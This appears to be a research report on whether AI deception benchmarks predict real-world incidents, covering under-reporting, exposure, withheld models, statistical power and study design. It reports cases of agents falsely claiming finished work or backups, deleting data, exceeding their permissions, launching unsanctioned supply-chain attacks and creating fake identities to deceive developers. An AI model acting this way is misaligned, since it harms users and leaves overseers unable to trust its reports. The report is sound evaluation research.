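Uncertainty about entries already in a database is easier to handle than uncertainty about missing reports. Kumar and colleagues had 113 records in which the agent's role was debatable. They classified all of them first one way and then the other, and found that between 27% and 42% of the events in which an agent acted had caused real harm. That range is wide but usable, because the number of doubtful records is known. For missing reports, researchers cannot put an upper limit on the real number of incidents without outside evidence about what share gets recorded.

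### Do drug regulators do any better?

Drug regulators have also faced underreporting for decades. They learn of many side effects through voluntary reports, such as those doctors and patients send to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of what share of adverse drug reactions go unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

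This is a sobering benchmark, because doctors are trained to recognise side effects and know where to report them. Mengesha and colleagues place drug-safety registries among their most reliable sources, from which an analyst can read a figure directly, but that is too generous for any registry that depends on voluntary reports. The variation matters as much as the median. Under-reporting of 82% to 98% means that between 18% and 2% of reactions are recorded, a ninefold difference. Part of this difference comes from the studies' methods and the reactions they covered, but a validation study for deception scores could tolerate far less variation.

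Researchers can estimate how many drug reactions go unreported because they can find the reactions without relying on reports. They can follow all the patients on a hospital ward, count the reactions, and check how many reached the regulator. If they find 100 and the regulator has reports of six, 94% went unreported. A doctor can often recognise a rash or a damaged liver even if the patient never suspected the drug.

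Drug reporting also has better denominators than AI incident reporting. Prescription and sales data show roughly how many people took a drug, and a patient's notes usually name the drug and the dose. Mengesha and colleagues observe that outsiders often don't know how many people use an AI product. Users also may not know which version of a model answered them.

The 6% figure from medicine can't be assumed to hold for the Observatory's 698 incidents, where it would imply a total of about 11,600. There is no reason to expect users of X to report a chatbot's lies at the same rate as doctors report side effects, and many of the 698 aren't deceptions. Researchers could still use the method from medicine, searching a sample of sessions thoroughly for deceptions and then counting how many of them reached the public record. They would have to do this separately for each model, since an average across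 models can't show whether one model hides its deceptions better than another.

### When does under-reporting do no harm?

Models can be compared fairly even if only a small share of their deceptions is recorded, provided that share is the same for every model. If Model A deceives 100 times and Model B 300 times, and 5% of each model's deceptions are recorded, the expected counts are five and 15. Both counts are far too low, but Model B's is still three times Model A's. Multiplying every model's count by the same number doesn't change the models' order or the correlation with deception scores. The main drawback is that chance affects smaller counts more.

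The share of deceptions that gets reported doesn't have to be exactly equal across models. If it varies for reasons unrelated to how much the models deceive or how they score, the variation will usually weaken the observed correlation without consistently favouring any kind of model. It is more dangerous if the share falls as deception becomes more frequent or more skilful, because this can reverse the correlation.

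Mengesha and colleagues rely on a similar argument that a trend in the count of incidents can be informative even when the count itself is badly wrong, as long as the tendency to report incidents stays roughly constant. They concede that this tendency often changes in practice because of viral stories, changing news cycles, new reporting laws and expanding databases, and that the argument doesn't help with harms that never enter the databases.

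Comparing models is harder still, because developers differ in candour and some products attract much more attention than others. The share of deceptions that gets recorded would be most similar for two successive versions of one coding agent, used by the same programmers in the same software, because the developer's disclosure policy and the users' habits would be much the same. Even then, the newer version would have a lower share if it had become better at hiding its false claims.

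## How do visible harm, heavy use and release decisions distort the record?

Two versions of the same coding agent may differ in how much damage they can do, how many people use them, and whether their developer released them. These differences affect how many incidents each version has on record, even if both are equally prone to deceive.

### Why do harmless lies stay out of the record?

A user has nothing to complain about when a coding agent falsely claims to have tested a program that happens to work. But if the same agent falsely claims to have backed up a database and then deletes the database, the user loses months of data, and a journalist may want to cover the story.

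The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so it could in principle include both cases. Richards and colleagues note that contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. But the database relies mostly on the press. The 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues analysed include at least 41 Tesla crashes and 44 scams, and nearly all of the scams used deepfakes.

*Whose Risks Count?*, the November 2026 study of corporate disclosures, combines 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC collection. Malicious use accounts for 43% of them, while only 13% are failures of AI systems themselves, the category where a deceptive model would most naturally belong.

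The study then compares 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with what those companies told investors. The companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, but they reported only 33 of the incidents themselves. Like most triggers in the incident-reporting laws described earlier, this threshold depends on damage, here to investors, so a false test report that costs nobody money has almost no chance of meeting it.

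The damage an AI system does also depends on what people have connected it to. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues call the model's error ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure around it, which did not require a person to confirm the alarm first. Across 1,331 incidents involving children, they found that harm appeared alongside deployment, governance and misuse problems more often than alongside defects in the model. Jiao and colleagues treat this finding as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure.

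An agent's permissions also distort the record. Suppose two companies each run the same model for a million sessions, and at each company it falsely claims 1,000 times to have made a backup. At the first, the agent can only suggest commands, and employees check that the backup exists before they delete anything. At the second, the agent can delete data, and does so after 2% of its false claims. The second company loses 20 databases and the first loses none, although the model deceives equally often at both. A researcher who gave severe incidents extra weight would be measuring permissions more than honesty.

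Permissions may also depend on the deception score. A company that sees a bad score in a system card may bar the model from deleting anything, in which case the most deceptive models could do the least visible damage.

The best available correction is to define the outcome by what the model did, regardless of the harm that followed. Every false claim to have finished a task would then count once, whether it led to the loss of a company's records or wasted a minute. The Loss of Control Observatory partly does this by accepting cases without harm. Researchers could also record what each agent had permission to do and compare only models with similar permissions. But screenshots seldom show an agent's permissions, and neither step would add the lies that people didn't notice or report.

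### How can a popular model look worse than it is?

*Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. (OpenAI is not registered, so its incidents aren't among the 1,901.) These totals don't rank the companies by honesty, because ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and Alphabet's total covers products as different as Google Search and the Gemini chatbot.

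The study also assigns each incident to the company that provided or deployed the AI system, not to the maker of a component such as the underlying model. If a small firm's agent runs on Claude and lies to a customer, the incident counts against the firm, not Anthropic, even though a researcher would want to check a deception score for Claude.

Heavy use can make a valid score look misleading. In the invented example below, four models' scores exactly match their true rates of deception, and the record captures 1% of each model's deceptions.

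| | Deception score | True rate per million sessions | Sessions (millions) | Deceptions | Recorded count | Recorded per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 4% | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 6% | 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Model D | 8% | 80 | 10 | 800 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with score | | +1 | | | −0.95 | +1 |

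Model D deceives most often per session but has the fewest incident reports, because few people use it. A researcher who had only the report counts would conclude that models with worse scores deceive less. This scenario is plausible because customers who take deception scores seriously would tend to choose models with better scores.

Dividing each count by the number of sessions recovers the true order, but only if the usage figures are fairly accurate. The four models would stay in the right order if every session estimate were within 10% of the truth. But if a researcher overestimated Model C's sessions as 40 million instead of 20 million, its rate would be 0.3 per million, and it would seem more honest than Model B.

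### Which usage figures exist?

The most ambitious public attempt to measure AI incidents relative to AI use comes from insurance. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure like road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they built one index of incidents and another of usage, and compared their growth from 2023 to 2025.

The usage index has five parts:

- weekly users of ChatGPT;
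- monthly users of Google's Gemini;
- daily messages to ChatGPT;
- tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) processed across providers;
- business spending on access to models, which counts double.

None of these figures is for a single model version. ChatGPT often offers several models at once, so outsiders can't divide its weekly users between, say, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes token counts by model, but only for its own traffic.

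The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on, for example, content moderation and banned accounts. By 2025 it had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one or two data series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only company disclosures with patchy 2023 data.

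Use seems to have grown faster than recorded incidents, but it is less clear whether AI systems became more reliable. Trout and colleagues acknowledge biases in the record. Public interest in AI leads to more reports, so recorded incidents and use can rise together for reasons unrelated to safety. But as AI becomes routine, each failure gets less coverage, and they suspect that this growing under-reporting has a much larger effect. If so, missing reports account for some of the 80% fall. Companies that spend more on detecting abuse also find more of it, and lawsuits depend partly on what lawyers think they can argue.

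Measures of usage are flawed too. Models that reason at length use far more tokens per answer, and Google's token count includes AI built into ordinary searches. The size of the fall also depends heavily on which measures are compared. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over the two years, but OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only about 12% between 2024 and 2025.

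The index's numerator is a bigger problem for a study of deception than any of these. It counts banned accounts and moderation actions, which mostly concern what users did with a model, so the index could halve without any model becoming more honest.

### What if people use the models for different things?

Suppose Model Y deceives twice as often as Model X in both chat and agent work, as their scores of 6% and 3% predict, but people use Model X mostly as an agent. Even exact session counts would not account for this pattern of use, because they count a one-line question the same as a day of unsupervised programming.

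| | Deceptions per million chats | Deceptions per million agent sessions | Share of sessions as an agent | Deceptions per million sessions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (score 3%) | 10 | 100 | 80% | 82 |
| Model Y (score 6%) | 20 | 200 | 10% | 38 |

Overall, Model X appears more than twice as deceptive as Model Y. Autonomy is a confounder because it affects the outcome and differs between the two models.

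A better unit of exposure can help. If a chat contains one claim about finished work and an agent session contains ten, dividing by claims gives 10 deceptions per million claims for Model X and 20 for Model Y, which ranks them correctly. This works so well only because the example assumes agents make more claims but are no more likely to lie in each one. Real agents may also lie more per claim, because their tasks are harder or nobody is watching.

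Capability can confound the comparison in the opposite direction and make a worthless test look good. People give more capable models longer and harder tasks, which give them more chances to hide a failure. On MASK, models trained with more computing power also lied more. If capability raises both the score and the number of incidents, the two will correlate even if the test measures only capability.

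According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

The usual correction is to compare equally capable models doing the same kind of work with the same permissions. Developers could do this from their logs, but outsiders don't have usage figures that detailed, and dividing an already small set of models into groups would leave very few in each. Adjusting for capability can also remove a real difference, because if better planning makes a model more willing to deceive, a good deception score should reflect that. A customer who wants to know which model will lie to its staff therefore needs the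 unadjusted rate for its own kind of work, while a researcher checking whether a test measures deception or only capability needs the adjusted rate.

### Can a good test erase the evidence that it works?

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the finding that the model showed more deception than its predecessor, at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it told users about its work.

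If the tests were right, the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra from customers protected them from being deceived. It also removed the chance to check the test results against real incidents. A researcher should treat the model's public incident record as missing data. Entering zero incidents would pair one of OpenAI's worse test results with a clean record, making the test look less predictive even if it had helped prevent incidents.

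Leaving withheld models out creates a different problem. Suppose a developer tests six models and releases only those that score below 10%.

| | Deception score | Deceptions per million sessions, if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 50 | Released |
| Model 2 | 4% | 30 | Released |
| Model 3 | 6% | 60 | Released |
| Model 4 | 8% | 40 | Released |
| Model 5 | 30% | 300 | Withheld |
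| Model 6 | 40% | 420 | Withheld |

The correlation between score and deception is 0.99 across all six models but exactly zero among the four released ones. The test is very good at telling highly deceptive models from fairly honest ones, but it can't rank models that are nearly alike, and only those are released. An outside researcher would therefore conclude that the test predicts nothing, even though it kept two very deceptive models off the market.

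Statisticians call this restriction of range. The more consistently developers act on a valid test, the narrower the range of released models becomes, and the less evidence of validity remains. There is a standard correction:

corrected correlation = r × U ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × U²)

Here r is the correlation among released models, and U is the standard deviation of scores among all tested models divided by their standard deviation among released models. If the standard deviation is 10 points for all models and 3 points for released ones, U is 3.33, and an observed correlation of 0.22 becomes 0.60.

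The formula assumes that one straight line relates scores to deception across the whole range, that models scatter equally around it everywhere, and that the developer selected on the score alone. OpenAI's decision doesn't fit the last assumption, because it also depended on whether the model exceeded its authority. The correction also magnifies errors. With the same U, observed correlations of 0.10 and 0.34 become 0.32 and 0.77. It wouldn't change the correlation in the table, because a correlation of zero stays zero.

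It also requires the scores of the withheld models, which developers have little reason to publish. The news reports about GPT-6.1 Astra describe more deception than before but give no rate.

Models that score badly but are released anyway would provide better evidence. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 despite its poor MASK result, so the model's incident record could help fill in the upper end of the range of deception scores, though only for coding. A developer could also use a withheld model for ordinary internal work under close monitoring and count its deceptions. Jain's statement that OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users suggests that a model below that bar could still be acceptable for some internal use. But an AI company's employees aren't typical users, and the company would have to publish its findings.

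### What if a developer releases the model with extra safeguards?

Even when a model is released, safeguards can hide its tendencies. Suppose one model would deceive users 200 times per million sessions, but a monitor blocks 90% of these attempts, leaving 20. Another model has no monitor and deceives users 40 times per million sessions. A test of both models without the monitor correctly gives the first a worse score, yet users of the second experience twice as much deception.

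This matters for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI did release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute got the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive developers.

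The two tests used different tasks, so both results could be correct. Incidents in real use would normally help show which test predicts better, but the institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the public uses it with them. If few incidents emerge, the institute's test may be a poor predictor, or the safeguards may be preventing them.

Testing the complete system, with the safeguards users get, would match the score to the outcome, but the score would apply only until the safeguards changed, which happens often. InfoCity's Russian-language news report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) says OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests when it released the GPT-6.2 models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already cut off internet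 access for its most capable models before it resumed training them. As a result, intrusions like the one at Medicare should become rarer, even if the models are as willing as before to attempt them.

Counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones would solve this problem, because a monitor that stops a lie also records it. But only the developer has those records, and they omit any lies the monitor didn't detect.

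Retraining also makes it harder to compare deception scores with incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, investigate what went wrong and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation. If OpenAI trained it on situations much like those in the test, its score could improve more than its honesty with customers. OpenAI could check for this by keeping some test scenarios out of training and comparing the model's results on those with its results on the rest. That check would not show whether the original result for GPT-6.1 Astra was right, and incidents involving GPT-6.2 Astra would reveal little about that either, because it is a different model.

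## How many models and incidents would a correlation need?

A study could have too little data even if every recorded incident were a real deception, every deception had the same chance of being recorded, and developers published exact session counts. It might include too few models, or too few incidents per model. Waiting longer brings in more incidents, at least until users move to a newer model, but it doesn't increase the number of models in the study.

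### How many models are enough?

Suppose a study of eight models finds a correlation of 0.5 between deception scores and incident rates. To work out how precise this is, statisticians convert the correlation, r, to a scale on which the error depends almost entirely on the number of models, n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.45. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to correlations gives a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The test could therefore predict deception very well or not at all, and models with worse scores might even deceive slightly less.

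By the same formula, a study needs about 13 models for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, if the true correlation is 0.7. It needs about 29 if the true correlation is 0.5 and 85 if it is 0.3. With eight models and a true correlation of 0.5, the chance of a significant result is only about one in four. A correlation across eight models has to exceed 0.71 to be significant, so if the true correlation is 0.5, any significant positive result will overstate it.

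Researchers comparing models often have samples this small. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models, with an interval from about −0.85 to +0.70, and rightly calls the result inconclusive. It recommends using at least 15–20 models, but even a sample of that size would have 80% power only if the true correlation were about 0.6 or more.

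Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to one extreme model, can need even larger samples. In simulations for *STAMP* (2026), a study of image-recognition models, 27 models gave just over 68% power to detect a true rank correlation of 0.5, compared with 77% from the formula above. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when checking whether two benchmarks agree. Ten may be enough if the benchmarks agree closely, but deception scores are unlikely to agree that closely with incidents.

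A correlation across only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) is an audit that compared several safety tests for AI agents. R-Judge asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks itself. Across the first seven models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off between the two. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

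Wang and colleagues then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the sets produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between the same R-Judge measure and a test of general knowledge was 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on 20. Even with 18 models, the smallest true correlation they could detect with 80% power was 0.62.

These comparisons were between tests, so adding a model only meant running more tests on it. In an incident study, each model also needs many real users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine models that four developers released during the five months of the Observatory's study. At that pace, it would take about 16 months to reach 29 models, and people's habits of using and reporting on AI would change in that time.

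### Why do models from the same company count for less?

The formulas above assume that each model is independent evidence. But models from one developer share training data, methods and staff, and their reported incidents depend on the same disclosure policy and many of the same users.

Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, tested 12 models on whether an office agent carries out only what the person asking has permission to request. The four models with the lowest safety rates, from 62.7% to 83.2%, all belong to ByteDance's Seed series. Any correlation between these rates and incidents reported on X would therefore depend heavily on how ByteDance's models differ from the others. Few of their Chinese users post on X, so the models might have no reported incidents there despite their low safety rates. The correlation would then make the test look misleading only because one company's users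 rarely post on X.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives the general warning that differences between model families could account for an entire correlation across models. A rough formula for the number of independent models to which a sample is equivalent is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × s × t)

Here m is the number of models per developer, s is the share of the variation in scores that lies between developers, and t is the same share for incident rates. With 24 models, four from each of six developers, and both shares at 80%, the effective number is 24 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.64), or about eight. (The formula works best when the true correlation is close to zero.)

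Wang and colleagues checked for this by leaving out one developer at a time. The correlation of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer they removed. Their strongest result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), after adjusting for general knowledge. When they resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval for that result ran from +0.17 to +0.97. The usual formula, which treats the 19 models as independent, would have given about +0.4 to +0.9.

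A validation study should report both checks. If the correlation disappears when one company is removed from the sample, it mostly reflects something about that company.

### How much of an incident count is luck?

If deceptions occur independently and each one has a small chance of being recorded, the number on record follows a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so if a model's expected count is four, the standard deviation is two. Such a model has a 96% chance of having between one and eight recorded incidents, and two equally deceptive models could easily have two and six.

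Whether this matters depends on how much the models really differ. Suppose the logarithms of their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a model one standard deviation above average deceives about 1.65 times as often as a typical one. On the log scale, luck adds a variance of roughly one divided by the average count, which gives:

reliability of the count ≈ 0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 1 ÷ average count)

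With an average of four incidents per model, the reliability is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.42 by Spearman's formula, even if the deception score had no random error.

| Average incidents per model | Reliability of the count | How a true correlation of 0.6 appears | Models needed for 80% power | Incidents needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
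| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 107 | 107 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 41 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 28 | 280 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 23 | 575 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 20 | 2,000 |

A study with many models needs only a few incidents for each, but any study would need about 19 models, even with unlimited incidents per model.

Comparing just two models requires many incidents, though not a large sample of models. If two models get equal use and one deceives twice as often, about two thirds of their combined incidents should involve that model. Distinguishing that share from an even split with 80% power takes about 70 incidents. It takes about 30 if one model deceives three times as often, and more than 190 if it deceives only 50% more often.

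The Observatory has 30 incidents that scored 7 or more, across all models over five months. If all 30 had involved the nine models released in that period, the average would be just over three per model. If all 30 had involved just two models, equally used and equally likely to be involved in an incident, a split of 20 to 10 or wider would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

METR's catalogue has the same weakness. It lists 13 incidents from system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and seven for Claude Opus 4.7. If the two models had the same underlying rate and the same exposure, a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between Mythos Preview's 13 incidents and the single incident for Claude Opus 4.6, so differences in disclosure or testing matter more in that comparison.

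Lowering the bar to a score of 5 raises the Observatory's total from 30 to 698. Spread evenly over ten models, that would be about 70 incidents each, and luck would no longer be much of a problem. But most of the added incidents are those in which an innocent explanation is hardest to rule out. A researcher can therefore choose between a small count with a lot of random noise and a large one with more errors recorded as deceptions. The large count is more dangerous because it looks precise, and the statistics don't show that it includes these errors.

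Luck affects deception scores much less than incident counts, because a tester can always add items. Wang and colleagues split each safety test with many items into random halves and found that the halves ranked the models almost identically, with an estimated reliability of at least 0.96. The exception was their closest measure to a deception test, which checks whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. It had only two scenarios, and its reliability was 0.70.

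### Is an attack by 700 agents one event or 700?

The Poisson calculations also assume that one incident doesn't make another more likely. That assumption fails for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they read each other's messages and joined in.

Suppose a model has nine unrelated incidents on record and one episode in which 700 of its agents misbehaved together. Counting agents gives a total of 709, which looks like plenty of data. But the total is almost entirely determined by whether that one episode happened. A standard measure of how many independent events such a total is worth is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared sizes:

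709² ÷ (9 × 1² + 700²) ≈ 1.03

Counting each agent separately, rather than counting the attack once, therefore reduces the evidence from ten events' worth to about one. A correlation with deception scores should count the attack once. The record should still include the number of agents, which matters for other purposes such as estimating harm.

Clusters of incidents with a single cause are probably common. For example, a flaw in a coding product could make its agent lose files in thousands of sessions with different users and then report that it had saved them. A researcher could count such a flaw once, or count every session and calculate the uncertainty by resampling sessions with the same cause as a group. Otherwise, the confidence interval for the correlation will be much too narrow.

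Existing records group events inconsistently. Incident 1633 in the AI Incident Database covers unsanctioned actions on the live internet by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Romanian news report *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* (Știrile ProTV) describes what appears to be the same case and names the models as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A study of individual models would have to split that entry in two.

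Such choices can greatly change the counts in the Observatory's data. One email deletion accounts for 112 of the 895 posts with credible evidence, so a count of posts would give a single event an eighth of the total weight. In another case, the software merged six posts about Claude deleting data into one incident. A further review found that they described six different users' losses, including a mobile app's directory, a database and a downloads folder, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues separated them into six incidents.

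The same review counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents. According to the researchers' descriptions, one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another is a follow-up to a codebase wipe, and a third is a round-up of several companies' failures. That leaves two distinct events, so Replit's count is more than twice what it should be. An error of this size hardly affects the total of 698, but it could move a product several places in a ranking.

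### Which studies could manage with less data?

A researcher could compare successive versions of the same product, since similar shares of their incidents are likely to be recorded. Suppose six products each get an upgrade that either doubles or halves the rate of deception, and the deception score rises or falls correctly each time. If the incident counts move in the same direction as the scores in all six cases, the result is statistically significant, because unrelated scores and counts would all agree or all disagree only about 3% of the time. With 30 incidents for each pair of versions, or 180 in all, the chance that all six agree is about three in four.

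This is much easier than finding a correlation across 29 independent models. But it is optimistic to assume that the rate doubles or halves, because many upgrades will change honesty only slightly. The researcher should also count incidents for both versions during the same weeks, when both are in use, because a viral story could otherwise raise the newer version's count. Six agreements would show only that scores track the direction of change within a product, so a customer choosing between two companies' models would still lack evidence.

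Matching the score to the outcome more closely also reduces the number of models needed. A general deception score may combine lies in press releases, invented credentials and concealed failures, while the incidents come mostly from coding agents. A better pairing would measure false claims of completed work in both. The tester could give an agent a program whose tests can't run, ask it to run them and measure how often it reports that they passed. The incident count would include only cases of the same kind. In one Observatory incident that fits well, an agent sent its user alerts about viral posts, with invented view counts and links, without having searched for any. It promised to stop when the user caught it, but continued.

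If the narrower pairing raised the true correlation from 0.3 to 0.7, the number of models needed would fall from 85 to 13. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such gains are possible. AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with another test of compliance with harmful requests, but only +0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks. Wang and colleagues caution that the strong result partly reflects the overlap between the two tests and isn't evidence of safety in general. A validation study would use overlapping measures on purpose, which is fine as long as nobody presents the result as covering all deception.

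A suitable statistical model can make better use of small counts. In a hierarchical Poisson model, the expected count for each AI model is its number of sessions multiplied by its rate, and:

log(rate) = a + b × deception score + developer effect + model effect

The number of sessions enters as an "offset", so doubling the sessions doubles the expected count. The study's aim is to estimate the coefficient b. If b is 0.05, a score ten points higher multiplies the rate by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The developer effect allows all of one company's models to have more or fewer recorded incidents than expected from their scores, and the model effect does the same for each individual model.

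Fitting a hierarchical model is better than calculating a rate for each AI model and correlating the rates. Suppose a little-used AI model has one incident in 10,000 sessions, while a typical rate is 20 per million sessions. Its raw rate is 100 per million, five times the typical one, but a typical AI model would have at least one incident in 10,000 sessions about 18% of the time. The hierarchical model gives this single incident little weight and pulls the estimate towards the average. It can also handle counts of zero, which have no logarithm.

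The developer effect can also absorb differences in candour, if each developer is equally candid about all its models. But then nearly all the information about b comes from comparing models from the same developer, so the study needs several from each. With only four developers, the statistical model can barely estimate how much developers differ, and its estimate will depend on the researcher's prior assumptions. The analysis also requires session counts for each AI model, which outsiders rarely have.

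### How can researchers avoid finding what they expect?

With so few data points, a small decision about how to score a benchmark can determine whether it appears to work or fail. Wang and colleagues correlated models' R-Judge scores with how well the models avoided blackmail and leaks. For the same 18 models, the correlation was +0.41 when the R-Judge score was the share of harmless records a model labelled correctly, −0.46 when it was the share of unsafe records labelled correctly, and +0.19 when the two shares had equal weight.

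A study of deception offers even more choices, since three possible scores, three definitions of an incident and three follow-up periods make 27 combinations. If no real relationship existed and the combinations were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 75%. The combinations overlap, so the true chance is lower, but with eight models any significant correlation would be above 0.71 and would look impressive.

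The remedy is to fix the list of models, the score, the definition of an incident, the follow-up period and the main analysis before counting starts, and to register them somewhere that records the date. Wang and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but they had no independent timestamp and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call all their analyses exploratory. In their original models, the correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks was −0.44. They predicted in writing that it would be between −0.20 and +0.25 in a larger sample, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate was −0.16, within the predicted range, but the interval still included −0.44, a failure that would have been easy to leave out if the prediction had not been written down.

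The people who classify incidents should also not know the models' scores. Someone who has just read that a model did badly on MASK may see a lie where they would otherwise see a mistake. The models' names should be hidden too, because the scores are often public. The Observatory instructs Claude Opus 4.6 to name the AI model and company in the same reply that scores the evidence. A validation study could instead use one program to remove the names and another to score what is left. The layout of some screenshots would still reveal the product, and a language model doing the scoring might recognise its own writing style.

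Wang and colleagues tried a form of blind coding, in which seven language models sorted the four safety tests by what they measure, using neutral descriptions that left out the results. The models agreed with the researchers in 27 of 28 judgements. But Wang and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the categories had already seen the results. In an incident study, somebody should write the definition of deception before anyone compares incident counts with deception scores.

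### Can the incidents used to build a test also validate it?

Real incidents are a good source of ideas for tests. Zhao and Lin based 18 of DeputyBench's 79 basic tasks on 37 public incidents. A test built this way is more likely to cover situations that arise in practice than one invented entirely in a laboratory.

Those 37 incidents therefore can't be evidence that the test predicts incidents. Suppose a model approves a fraudulent payment, a tester turns the case into a task, and the same model fails the task. The score matches the record only because the tester built the task from it, so the match doesn't show whether the test would have identified that model beforehand. Zhao and Lin don't claim otherwise, and their test concerns permissions rather than deception, but a developer of deception tests could easily make this mistake when presenting a benchmark as grounded in real cases.

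Splitting the incidents by date solves most of the problem. A tester could build the test from incidents up to the end of June, score the models, and compare the scores only with incidents that begin later. The later set should exclude delayed reports of earlier incidents. At least one version of the analysis should also exclude new incidents that repeat a flaw used in the test, to show whether the scores predict incidents involving other flaws.

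Developers read the same incident reports and may train their next models on the published cases, so the test also needs some tasks the developers haven't seen.

### What can a single incident show?

Some claims can be tested without a correlation. If a company says that its model never reports work it hasn't done, one confirmed case proves the company wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly describe their findings as "real-world proofs of existence" for behaviour that researchers had mostly seen in experiments. But confirming a case requires strong evidence. Four posts in their data describe payment confirmations that Grok invented. These would refute such a claim only if a log or shared chat established what Grok had written and that no payment had taken place.

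However, one case of deception doesn't refute a low deception score. A low score would be fair for a model that deceives in one of every 100,000 sessions, but that model will still deceive about ten times in a million sessions.

An absence of cases is informative only if someone has looked for them. If a model deceives at a rate p, the chance of seeing no deceptions in N independent sessions is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ N, so a researcher who finds none can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ N, a result known as the "rule of three". Finding no deceptions in 10,000 sessions would put the rate below three in 10,000, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions without a deception. The sessions also have to resemble the use being studied, since 10,000 recipe requests would provide little evidence about how often coding agents deceive.

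The rule assumes that the monitor catches every deception. If it catches only a fraction d of deceptions, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (N × d). For 10,000 sessions, the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000 if the monitor catches one deception in five.

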